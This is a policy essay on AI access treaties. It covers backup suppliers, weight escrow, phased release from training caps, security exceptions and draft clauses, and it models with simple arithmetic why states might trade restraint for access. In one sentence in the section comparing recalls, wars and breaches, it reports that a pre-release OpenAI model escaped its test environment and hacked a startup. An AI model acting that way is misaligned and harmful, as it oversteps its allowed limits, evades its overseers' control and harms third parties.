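A second supplier protects a party if the first stops completely. Suppose each supplier state cuts the party off in one year out of 20. If their decisions were unrelated, both would cut it off in the same year about once in 400 years. In practice the risk is higher, because a newly discovered flaw may affect both models and a world crisis may lead both governments to keep their chips at home.

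The two suppliers have to be in different states, because a single American order could stop two American companies from supplying models, or close the "trusted partners" route that G7 governments discussed. India's halt on vaccine exports exposed a similar weakness in COVAX. For now, China is the obvious second source. Finke estimates that its models are about seven months behind, a gap that most tax offices could tolerate, though it would inconvenience a software team.

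The backup supplier also needs idle capacity. An annex could name a standby supplier state for each party, set a retainer for it, and require it to take over within 72 hours. The first supplier state must not be able to punish a party for keeping a rival's model ready.

### Weights held in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and releases it only if agreed events occur. Software makers sometimes leave their source code with an escrow agent so that customers can maintain a product if its maker goes bankrupt.

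For an AI model, the supplier would deposit the encrypted weights, the software that runs them and the model's safeguards with an agent in a neutral state. The agent would run the technical body's tests on the deposited copy to check that the supplier had not substituted a weaker model. If the supply failed, the neutral body and the party would combine their shares of the key, and an approved operator would run the model, so the party would get the service without holding the weights.

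The operator would need chips as well as weights. Running the full quota of the 100-million-person party in the earlier examples costs about $173 million a year, so a standby site with a tenth of that capacity might cost about $17 million. The chips must be in place before the party gives anything up. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned users. A state that waited for a cut-off before buying chips might need a licence from the government that cut it off.

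Export law could also block the deposit or its release. Rozenshtein thinks export controls fit weights better than any other part of a model. The June controls covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so under similar controls the agent might need a licence even to pass the weights to an operator in the same country. The supplier state should therefore license the deposit and any later release together, before restraint begins.

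Suppliers will worry most about theft, so they would prefer to deposit only old models. But the best open-weight model was about three months behind the proprietary frontier in December 2026. At that gap, a deposited model more than three months old would be worse than a free download for most purposes. Escrow is therefore worth its cost mainly for the newest models, which suppliers least want to deposit. Many parties would do better to spend the money on chips and run an open-weight model. That could change if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best work, so the treaty could require deposits only when open-weight models are more than, say, nine months behind the frontier.

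### Release from restraint

If nobody restores the supply, the party should be free to build again. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already offers a version of this, by letting a state specially affected by a material breach suspend the treaty between itself and the state at fault. But that might not free it from a promise of restraint it also owes to every other party, and Article 65 normally requires three months' notice. If a security exception permits the cut-off, there is no breach, so the party would have to keep its promise even after losing access to the models.

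The clause should therefore release parties from their commitment to restraint if the service stops, no matter who is to blame, with two exceptions. A party that caused the cut-off by cheating should remain bound. All parties should also remain bound after a confirmed recall of dangerous models for all users, because releasing them would allow more countries to start building similar models.

Releasing a cut-off party from its restraints is dangerous for states that had nothing to do with the dispute, because it adds another developer when relations are already poor. Gradual release limits the danger. After 30 days without adequate service, the party could hire engineers and order chips. After 90 days its cap on training compute could rise tenfold, and after 180 days a hundredfold. If the original cap were 10^24 operations, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would need at least four months to use the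 first increase, and more likely nine or ten, because chips rarely reach their top speed in training. The supplier state would have plenty of time to restore service, and inspections would continue throughout.

A party's threat to train its own models works only if it is able to do so. The party would be wise to keep a modest team that adapts existing models, tests new ones and trains small ones below the cap. Such a team would cost far less than a frontier laboratory and would also be useful while access continues.

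### A recall, a war, a bankruptcy and a breach

The protections work quite differently depending on why the service has stopped.

| Protection | Safety recall | War with the supplier state | Supplier company fails | Proven breach by the party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed grounds | Allow it, for the dangerous model only | Allow it | No effect | Allow it |
| Notice | Reasons within a day | Unlikely | Depends on the company's finances | 60 days |
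| Independent finding | Ends a baseless recall within a week | Probably ignored | Not needed | Comes first |
| Minimum service | A safe fallback model | Probably stops | Stops unless someone pays to run it | Essential services for 90 days |
| Second supplier | Works unless its model shares the flaw | Works if its state stays neutral | Works well | Must also stop |
| Escrow | Releases only a safe model | Works if the site is out of reach | Works well | No release |
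| Release from restraint | Not if the recall covers everyone | Yes | Yes, if no replacement arrives | No |

Supplier states must be able to carry out real recalls, and this is compatible with rules on when they may use that power. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July 2026, after a pre-release OpenAI model got out of its test environment and hacked a startup. One of them, Ted Lieu, had also signed the June letter that questioned the order against Anthropic.

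In a war between the party and its supplier state, written promises will probably fail, because no government is likely to keep running models for an enemy's ministries on a panel's orders. Chips, a local model and a neutral second supplier would still be useful. If the supplier state is at war with a third country instead, it may want the computing capacity for itself. The party should then keep its share, as in any other shortage.

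Rules about suspension don't help when a supplier fails, because nobody has suspended access. The supplier state should require each supplier to set aside enough money to run the service for 90 days, and the duty to serve should bind whoever buys the business.

After a proven breach, every supplier state has to act on the finding. Otherwise a party could train a forbidden model, lose its American service and carry on with a Chinese one.

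### Security exceptions

Many trade treaties let a state set aside its promises for national security reasons. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allows a government to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. The World Trade Organization's agreement on services has similar wording.

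The words "it considers" let a government judge for itself whether it has a good reason to break the promise. In 2019 a trade panel held that it could still review whether an emergency existed and whether the government had acted in good faith. But when panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, the United States disputed their authority and appealed to a body that had no serving judges.

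Such an exception would do even more damage in an access clause because, unlike steel, a frontier model that can find software flaws is always a security matter. A supplier state could have used this wording to justify the whole June order. A general security exception elsewhere in the treaty could cancel the access clause even if it does not refer to that clause.

It would be hard to persuade any supplier state to accept a treaty with no exception. A better approach is to limit the exception to armed conflict between the two states and let a panel decide whether such a conflict exists. A supplier state that used the exception would have to pay for the replacement service, and the other party's release from restraint would begin. The supplier state could still put its own security first, but it would have to weigh that against the return of a competitor.

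Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state can't use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty, but American courts apply a later act of Congress even if it conflicts with an earlier treaty. The United States should therefore exempt the treaty service from export licensing before any party closes a laboratory. Congress could still repeal the exemption, which is another reason for parties to invest in backups that don't depend on American law.

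### Specimen wording

The numbers in brackets are suggestions.

1. No supplier state shall suspend, restrict or degrade a restraining party's access, or ask a supplier to do so, except because of (a) a serious danger in a particular model, (b) a breach by that party that the panel has found, or (c) armed conflict between the two states.
2. A suspension under 1(a) shall apply equally to comparable users in the supplier state. The supplier state shall give written reasons within [24] hours. The suspension shall end after [7] days unless the technical body confirms that the model adds a serious danger beyond that of other available models.
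3. Before the panel rules on a breach, the party shall have [60] days to reply and to remedy it. If the panel finds a breach, the services listed in the Annex shall keep their access for a further [90] days.
4. During any suspension under 1(a), the party shall receive the most capable vetted model that the danger does not affect, in the same quantity.
5. If the service stops for any other reason, including a supplier's insolvency, the supplier state shall provide a comparable service within [72] hours, at its own expense. If it does not, the standby supplier state named in the Annex shall do so, and the first state shall pay.
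6. If a party receives less than half its entitlement for [30] days in any year, it may recruit staff and acquire chips for training. After [90] such days its training cap shall rise tenfold, and after [180] a hundredfold. This paragraph does not apply after a proven breach or during a confirmed recall that covers all users.
7. When full service has run for [90] days without interruption, the original cap shall apply again to new training. The party may keep and use any model it lawfully trained in the meantime.
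8. No security exception elsewhere in this treaty applies to this article. The panel may decide whether an armed conflict exists.
9. Before any party's restraint begins, each supplier state shall exempt the service, and any deposit or release of weights under this treaty, from export licensing.

Paragraph 6 counts days across a whole year so that a supplier state can't restore the service every 29 days to restart the count. Suppliers will probably object most to paragraph 7, because it would let the party keep a model of its own after the dispute ends. But if the party had to delete that model, it would be as dependent as before, and the supplier state would lose little by cutting it off again.

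## Testing whether access would persuade a state to restrain itself

A government considering an access clause must weigh access to models that another state can cut off against a laboratory of its own that may never catch up. No state has made this choice for AI yet. Simple arithmetic can show which terms matter most, and governments' actions since June 2026 give some idea of how they would choose.

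### The arithmetic

Let a be the yearly value to the state of access under the treaty, beyond what it could get from open-weight models. Let q be the yearly chance that the supplier permanently cuts off access, and L the one-off loss if that happens, such as the cost of rebuilding software and the harm from interrupted services. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a dollar of benefit next year, so a d of 0.95 means that dollar is worth 95 cents today.

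The total value of access, V, is this year's benefit plus the discounted value of what may follow. With probability 1 − q, the state still has access next year, and its position is worth V again. With probability q, it suffers the loss L and falls back on open-weight models. So

V = a + d[(1 − q)V − qL],

which rearranges to

V = (a − dqL) / (1 − d(1 − q)).

The state gains from signing if V is greater than D, the value of staying free to develop frontier models.

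Suppose a is $10 billion a year, L is $40 billion, d is 0.95 and D is $50 billion. These numbers are illustrative, as are the dollar values for a, L, V and D below.

| Yearly chance of permanent cut-off | Value of access (V) | Better than D = $50 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 billion | Yes |
| 2% | $134 billion | Yes |
| 5% | $83 billion | Yes |
| 10% | $43 billion | No |
| 20% | $10 billion | No |

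The break-even point is a yearly risk of just under 9 percent, or about one permanent cut-off every 11 years. In general, the break-even risk is (a − (1 − d)D) / (d(L + D)).

In this example, reliability matters at least as much as the quality of the model. At a 20 percent risk, the supplier would have to double the yearly value of access to make the state sign, or cut the risk to 8 percent with the same model. If a local backup and a right to resume training reduced L to $10 billion, the state could tolerate a risk of about 13 percent.

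Nobody can measure q yet. The June suspension lasted 18 days, but it showed governments how quickly a permanent cut-off could begin. The formula also treats a and L as fixed, although both grow as more public services come to depend on the model. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that European public administration had not yet built American models deeply into its work. A cut-off would therefore harm Europe less now than after ten years under a treaty, and a government should use the later figure when it decides.

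### What a state could have without signing

Most states can already buy access to frontier models and would keep it if they refused the treaty. Simply comparing V with D therefore overstates the treaty's appeal.

Suppose commercial access is just as useful as treaty access but carries a 10 percent yearly risk of cut-off, while the treaty reduces that risk to 5 percent. Commercial access is worth $43 billion and treaty access $83 billion. Signing adds only $40 billion, so a state that valued its freedom to develop at $50 billion would refuse. The treaty would have to reduce the risk to about 4 percent for that state to sign. A slightly smaller reduction would probably be enough in practice, because a state with good models of its own gains less from buying foreign ones.

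A supplier state could raise the cost of refusing by barring its companies from serving states that don't sign. The full $83 billion would then count in the treaty's favour. But the threat is weak if China keeps selling to those states, and could drive them away. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Saif Khan, a former US Commerce Department official, as saying that much of the world would probably lean towards Chinese open-weight models after the June controls.

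Open-weight models reduce both a and L, since a state that can download a good substitute gains less from access and loses less when it ends. Suppose better open-weight models halve a to $5 billion and cut L to $10 billion. The risk that the state can tolerate falls from almost 9 percent to about 4 percent, because in this example the drop in a lowers it by more than the drop in L raises it. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the proprietary frontier, so a treaty that allows a similar lag offers very little beyond hosting and a lower price.

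That gap could widen. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, questions whether China will keep publishing strong models once other countries depend on them. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, expect security agencies to press for an end to open releases as the models become more dangerous. If they are right, access will become more valuable. A state might then do best to wait, unless the treaty offers early signatories better terms.

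The United States also promises access without asking anyone to stop developing AI. The State Department launched Pax Silica, its coalition for AI supply chains, in December 2025 with eleven signatories, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, participants promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration encourages joint work on frontier models and does not commit participants to forgo them.

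The promise is easy to make and gives partners little protection. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as a non-binding statement of intent. Japan and South Korea had joined before June 2026, but the Commerce Department's order still shut out their citizens along with everyone else's. An access clause could therefore still offer these countries something they lack, but a supplier state that has just welcomed them as partners will find it awkward to demand restraint in return for access it has already half promised.

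Ten states, including the United States, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), went further on 15 November by signing the San Francisco Declaration. According to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed on a common framework for identifying and protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure, and stressed mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies. They also proposed five working groups, one of which would promote the use of AI across the economy. The signatories have to guard technology from hostile states, which limits whom they can share it with but doesn't stop them from building it.

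The United States may want loyalty in return. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would tell partners they can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with those of Pax Silica. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The immediate target seems to be the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan has joined both this organization and Pax Silica. Governments that collect offers by joining several groups will compare an access clause with the other offers they have.

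### China

China is a poor candidate for a deal that trades restraint for access. If access is worth $10 billion a year (a), even a perfectly reliable supply is worth only $200 billion in total, and a government that sees AI as the basis of its future economy and military power will value its own programme far above that. If it valued that programme at $500 billion (D), access would have to be worth more than $25 billion a year, even with no risk of cut-off.

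China would also gain less than other large countries from American models. Its developers make the best open-weight models, so access would mainly give it comparable models several months sooner. The risk of losing access would be high, and a Chinese planner would reasonably treat any American promise of it as temporary. American suppliers already refuse to serve China, and according to Brookings, Washington required licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025, then reversed the decision.

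Chips would be a stronger offer than model access because China can't yet make enough advanced ones itself, but they would come with inspections that China might refuse. The most plausible deal between the two governments would limit both, with each accepting restraint because the other does. China would then take part as a supplier state.

China's participation would still change the test for other states. If China agreed to stop publishing its strongest models, a would rise for every state that now downloads them. If it stayed outside the treaty and offered its own models on easier terms, few states would accept restraint in return for American access. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), condemned the November declaration as an "exclusive small circle". A treaty written only by the United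 States and its partners would probably draw the same criticism.

### States that might build, alone or together

The value of staying free to develop, D, depends on the chance of success. Suppose a competitive national model would be worth $280 billion and trying to build one costs $20 billion. With a 25 percent chance of success, D is $50 billion, as in the first example. With a 10 percent chance, D falls to $8 billion, and the state could accept a cut-off risk of about 21 percent, if we ignore what it could buy commercially.

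The record so far suggests that any single country has a low chance of matching the leading American or Chinese models. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney points out that France, the UAE, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have each invested billions in domestic AI without doing so. Money alone doesn't guarantee success for companies either. AI Frontiers observes that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026 and still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic.

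Abecassis and colleagues agree that no mid-sized economy can keep up alone. They project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the cluster for it $20.6 billion. They warn that their method for projecting these figures is unreliable. A developer also has to pay for experiments, failed runs and the next generation of models.

They see states as facing a choice between dependency, in which a state relies on foreign models that others can restrict, and weakness, in which it avoids those models and falls behind. They propose a joint project instead. Members would pool chips, researchers and specialised data, and each would have a guaranteed right to use the results. The members would govern the project themselves, so no outside government could withdraw the model.

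An access clause competes with this plan. If pooling raised the chance of success to 50 percent at the same cost to each member, D would rise to $120 billion, and a member would accept the treaty only if the risk of being cut off were below 3 percent. A supplier state that wants restraint should therefore make its offer before such a project has buildings and staff.

The case for joint building has some weak points. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China, a figure that includes people who left those countries long ago and have good reasons to stay in California. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 1.08 million in the United States. The plan also relied on five European "gigafactories"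 with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but Brookings reports that the European Commission opened the tender only on 30 July 2026.

A fair comparison also has to count the risk of cut-off for a joint project, since Abecassis and colleagues assume that it would use American chips. If there were a one-in-three chance that the United States withheld the chips after the members had spent their money, the value of the project in the example would fall from $120 billion to about $73 billion. The risk of cut-off that a state could tolerate under the treaty would then double to nearly 6 percent.

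### How governments reacted to June

European politicians responded to the suspension by calling for independence. CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes a Commission spokesman who said the case "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty", and a member of the European Parliament who wanted Europe to build its own frontier AI. AI Frontiers reports similar calls from French and Dutch party leaders.

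Europe acted more cautiously. The EU joined Pax Silica in late June, within weeks of the order, although France had at first opposed joining. The gigafactory tender offered up to €10 billion of public money in the hope of attracting at least €20 billion from investors. Brookings judges that the public commitment had shrunk since early 2025. Europe's governments evidently want more independence, but they haven't yet paid what a frontier programme would cost.

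Australia's response was closer to what an access clause assumes. Its defence minister called for the country to "build some agency" in AI, while the United States Studies Centre advised against building a frontier model and recommended priority access for allies instead. Australia had waited two months for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview, so faster access has obvious value to it. The centre also mentions reports that the United Kingdom was lobbying for a list of approved countries. Both governments hope to get better access as allies, so they would have little reason to accept restraint in return for it.

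Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics fault the coalition for leaving out Canada, which lacks even the soft promise of access that members have. Canada could offer valuable restraint because it has a developer, Cohere. However, AI Frontiers cites Cohere's merger with Germany's Aleph Alpha as an example of middle powers working together, and if Cohere is now partly a German project, Canada may not be able to promise restraint alone.

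Japan and South Korea are spending on models that an access treaty might not need to ban. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is developing models for robots, factories and transport. South Korea supports several competing groups of companies, and four of their models from the first half of 2026 made Epoch AI's list of notable models. For all of 2025, the list has eight South Korean models, 35 Chinese and 59 American.

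The level of the treaty's cap would determine how much these countries gave up. Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. Even if a Rubin were no faster than an H100, the cluster would reach 10^24 operations in about ten hours. A cap at that level would end most of the project unless it qualified for an exemption. A cap just below the frontier would barely affect Noetra, so Japan could sign without giving up much. The supplier states would gain less safety from the higher cap, but Japan would be far more likely to agree to it.

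### Importing, and keeping a choice

Leicht thinks middle powers should import frontier AI and stop trying to build it. In the test's terms, D is small because the attempt will probably fail, and may even be negative if a government forces its own firms to use a second-rate national model. Leicht also warns that such projects fail slowly, because ministers who have spent hundreds of millions tend to wait another year before admitting defeat.

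Leicht, who also co-wrote a plan for a US export programme, would have governments secure access without an access clause. They would sign long-term framework agreements with several developers, negotiate jointly and use their own strengths as leverage. Europe, Japan and South Korea, for example, supply lithography machines, memory chips and materials that American companies need. If cutting off importing countries would also hurt the state supplying the models, q falls without any promise of restraint.

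Leicht expects a complete cut-off to be rare because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. The June suspension only partly supports this, since Washington restored access within weeks but had issued the order despite the risk to its credibility.

He also wants allied countries to maintain a developer such as Mistral, somewhat behind the frontier, as a shared fallback. This matters to a drafter because if the treaty allows a fallback developer, L falls and the state can accept more risk. If a strict cap rules out the fallback, the supplier has to offer much more reliable access to make up for its loss.

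Brookings proposes that middle powers preserve choice at several levels without trying to match either superpower. They would share some training runs and data, make it easy to move software between suppliers, and keep open-weight models in reserve. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, where it matters who controls the operator. An access clause could fit this strategy if it guaranteed a second supplier and did not restrict specialised models. The strategy would be hard to reconcile with a clause that banned all large shared training runs, or that came with the exclusivity described in the State Department's draft letter.

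Leicht and Brookings both show that a state can reduce its dependence without a treaty. To persuade such a state, a supplier has to promise something that leverage and careful purchasing don't already provide. The most convincing offers are early access for cyber defence and a guaranteed share during a shortage, because other customers can't simply buy them when capacity runs out.

### States that could not build

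For a country with no prospect of building a frontier model, D, the value of its freedom to develop one, may be close to zero. If it valued that freedom at $5 billion and the treaty offered access worth $40 billion more than what it could buy commercially, signing would be an easy decision. Even if the benefits were much smaller, it would give up very little by signing.

Such a country would weigh the offer against its alternatives. A ministry that mainly needs translation and help with forms may do nearly as well with an open-weight model, so access could be worth only a few million dollars to it. China also offers models and the infrastructure to run them. Axios reported that Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, said at a CNAS panel in June that China can often provide both for free or at a much lower cost.

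These states will probably care more about free use, training and local hosting than about a short capability lag. They may also ask for something that requires no computing power from suppliers, such as votes on the body that tests models. Even if many such states signed, that would be weak evidence that access had changed anyone's behaviour.

### The UAE's promise and the Saudi refusal

The UAE is the closest example of a state that gave up a sensitive technology in return for cooperation. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, it renounced uranium enrichment and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Officials call this commitment the "gold standard".

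Few others have followed. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 such US agreements in force, of which only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the standard. Washington never made it a condition for many of the other 24 partners, so they didn't all reject it. A formal promise is still unusual, even though most states choose not to enrich.

The UAE's decision easily passes the test. D was small because the UAE had no enrichment plant to close and, as Menton notes, most states have concluded that buying enriched uranium is cheaper than making it. L was also small because a fuel load lasts a long time. A state with a working AI laboratory would give up much more than the UAE did.

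Prestige also seems to have helped. Nour Eid, a researcher on nuclear policy in the Middle East, told DW that the UAE cared more about being the first Arab nation with nuclear power than about military ambitions. It could become the first without enriching uranium.

According to Menton, the UAE can seek to revise its deal if the United States gives a neighbour more permissive terms. FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, describes the trigger as an American offer of enrichment technology elsewhere in the region. The difference between these accounts matters now because of Saudi Arabia.

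The United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated over a nuclear deal for more than a decade. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), earlier efforts stalled because Saudi Arabia would not renounce enrichment and reprocessing or accept the IAEA's more intrusive inspections. The Trump administration dropped both conditions. The two countries' energy ministers signed the deal on 20 and 22 July 2026, and the text went to Congress on 24 August. On 3 December, the Arab Gulf States Institute still expected the deal to enter into force that month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

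The agreement could allow enrichment of up to 20 percent, subject to a two-year joint study, but doesn't oblige the United States to provide the technology. Saudi Arabia has therefore received more permissive terms but not yet an enrichment plant. The UAE could ask for a revision now under Menton's description, but might have to wait under FDD's.

Saudi Arabia held out successfully although it had no power reactor. It had invited bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, so it could turn to other suppliers. Steptoe's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* quotes a commentator close to the royal court who warned that the kingdom could choose China if Washington pushed too hard. American companies also wanted the business. A Gulf state facing a demand to give up frontier AI could use the same tactics, with Chinese models as the alternative.

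A supplier can also change its terms late, as the United States did. After the signing, President Trump insisted that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. AGSI notes that the agreement's text doesn't mention this condition. The administration then sent the text to Congress unchanged, while officials maintained that cooperation would still require Saudi Arabia to join. A state that accepts restraint should expect similar demands, and the treaty should state that no conditions apply beyond those in its text.

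An AI treaty will probably need an equal-terms rule to persuade the first states to sign, since each will fear that states that hold out will get better terms. The rule could read, "If a supplier state grants another state comparable access in return for a lighter restraint, a restraining party may claim the lighter restraint unless the supplier state improves its access within 90 days." Without the option to improve access, the supplier could not prevent one concession to a stubborn government from loosening the limits on every party. The panel should decide which offers are comparable.

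### Security and status

Some critics will object that the test overlooks why states pursue powerful technology. States fear their rivals and want respect, and access to someone else's model, however good, provides neither security nor respect. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, and cheap reactor fuel does not remove that motive.

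The objection is mostly right for the largest powers. If security and status raise D above $200 billion, no level of reliability in the example will make the state sign. The treaty would also exclude military use in most cases, so a government that wanted AI for its armed forces would have to get it elsewhere. Leicht argues that a country needs AI as good as its adversaries' to defend itself. An access clause can meet part of that need by giving cyber defenders early use of strong models, but it can't guarantee that access during a war with the supplier state.

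Much of the fear in other states is of a particular neighbour, and that neighbour's restraint can reduce it. The treaty could let two rivals sign as a pair, with their promises taking effect on the same day and each country's inspectors present in the other's data centres. Argentina and Brazil already have a regional nuclear safeguards arrangement with the IAEA. A similar arrangement for AI would provide some of the security that access does not, and access would then be one of several benefits.

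States can gain status in more ways than the objection assumes. The UAE took pride in operating reactors. J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* summarises Saudi Arabia's complaint that renouncing enrichment would mean unequal treatment among members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI treaty could address some of that complaint by giving a restraining state an equal vote on access, a testing centre on its territory, and models that its own scientists adapt to local needs. It should also avoid presenting restraint as something that only less important countries accept. In June, a UAE minister told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy" through work with trusted partners. A right to access that the supplier can't withdraw at will fits that aim better than access that depends on good relations with Washington.

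### Fear of the technology itself

MIRI's draft agreement depends on a different motive. It assumes that leaders have come to see superintelligence as a danger to everyone, including the country that builds it. Such leaders would place little or even negative value on the freedom to develop it. Their main reasons to accept restraint would be fear and access to chips, which the draft reserves for members, so they would hardly need the promise of a share in someone else's model.

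Shared fear also changes the test. Suppose a state would gain $100 billion if every state held back, and there is a 20 percent chance that its signature would decide whether they do. Signing is then worth an extra $20 billion, so the state in the first example could accept a cut-off risk of almost 13 percent. For a small country whose signature doesn't affect what others do, the extra value is close to zero, because it would enjoy the safer world anyway.

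Governments have recently shown little sign of such fear. Thirty-five countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity at the Pax Silica summit in June. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, said the declaration's central idea was that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). The US still had its own controls on Fable 5 in force at the time.

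A serious accident could change that within weeks, and frightened governments might then agree to stop without bargaining over tokens or lag. They would still have tax offices and hospitals that run on foreign models, and would immediately want to know who was obliged to keep those models running.
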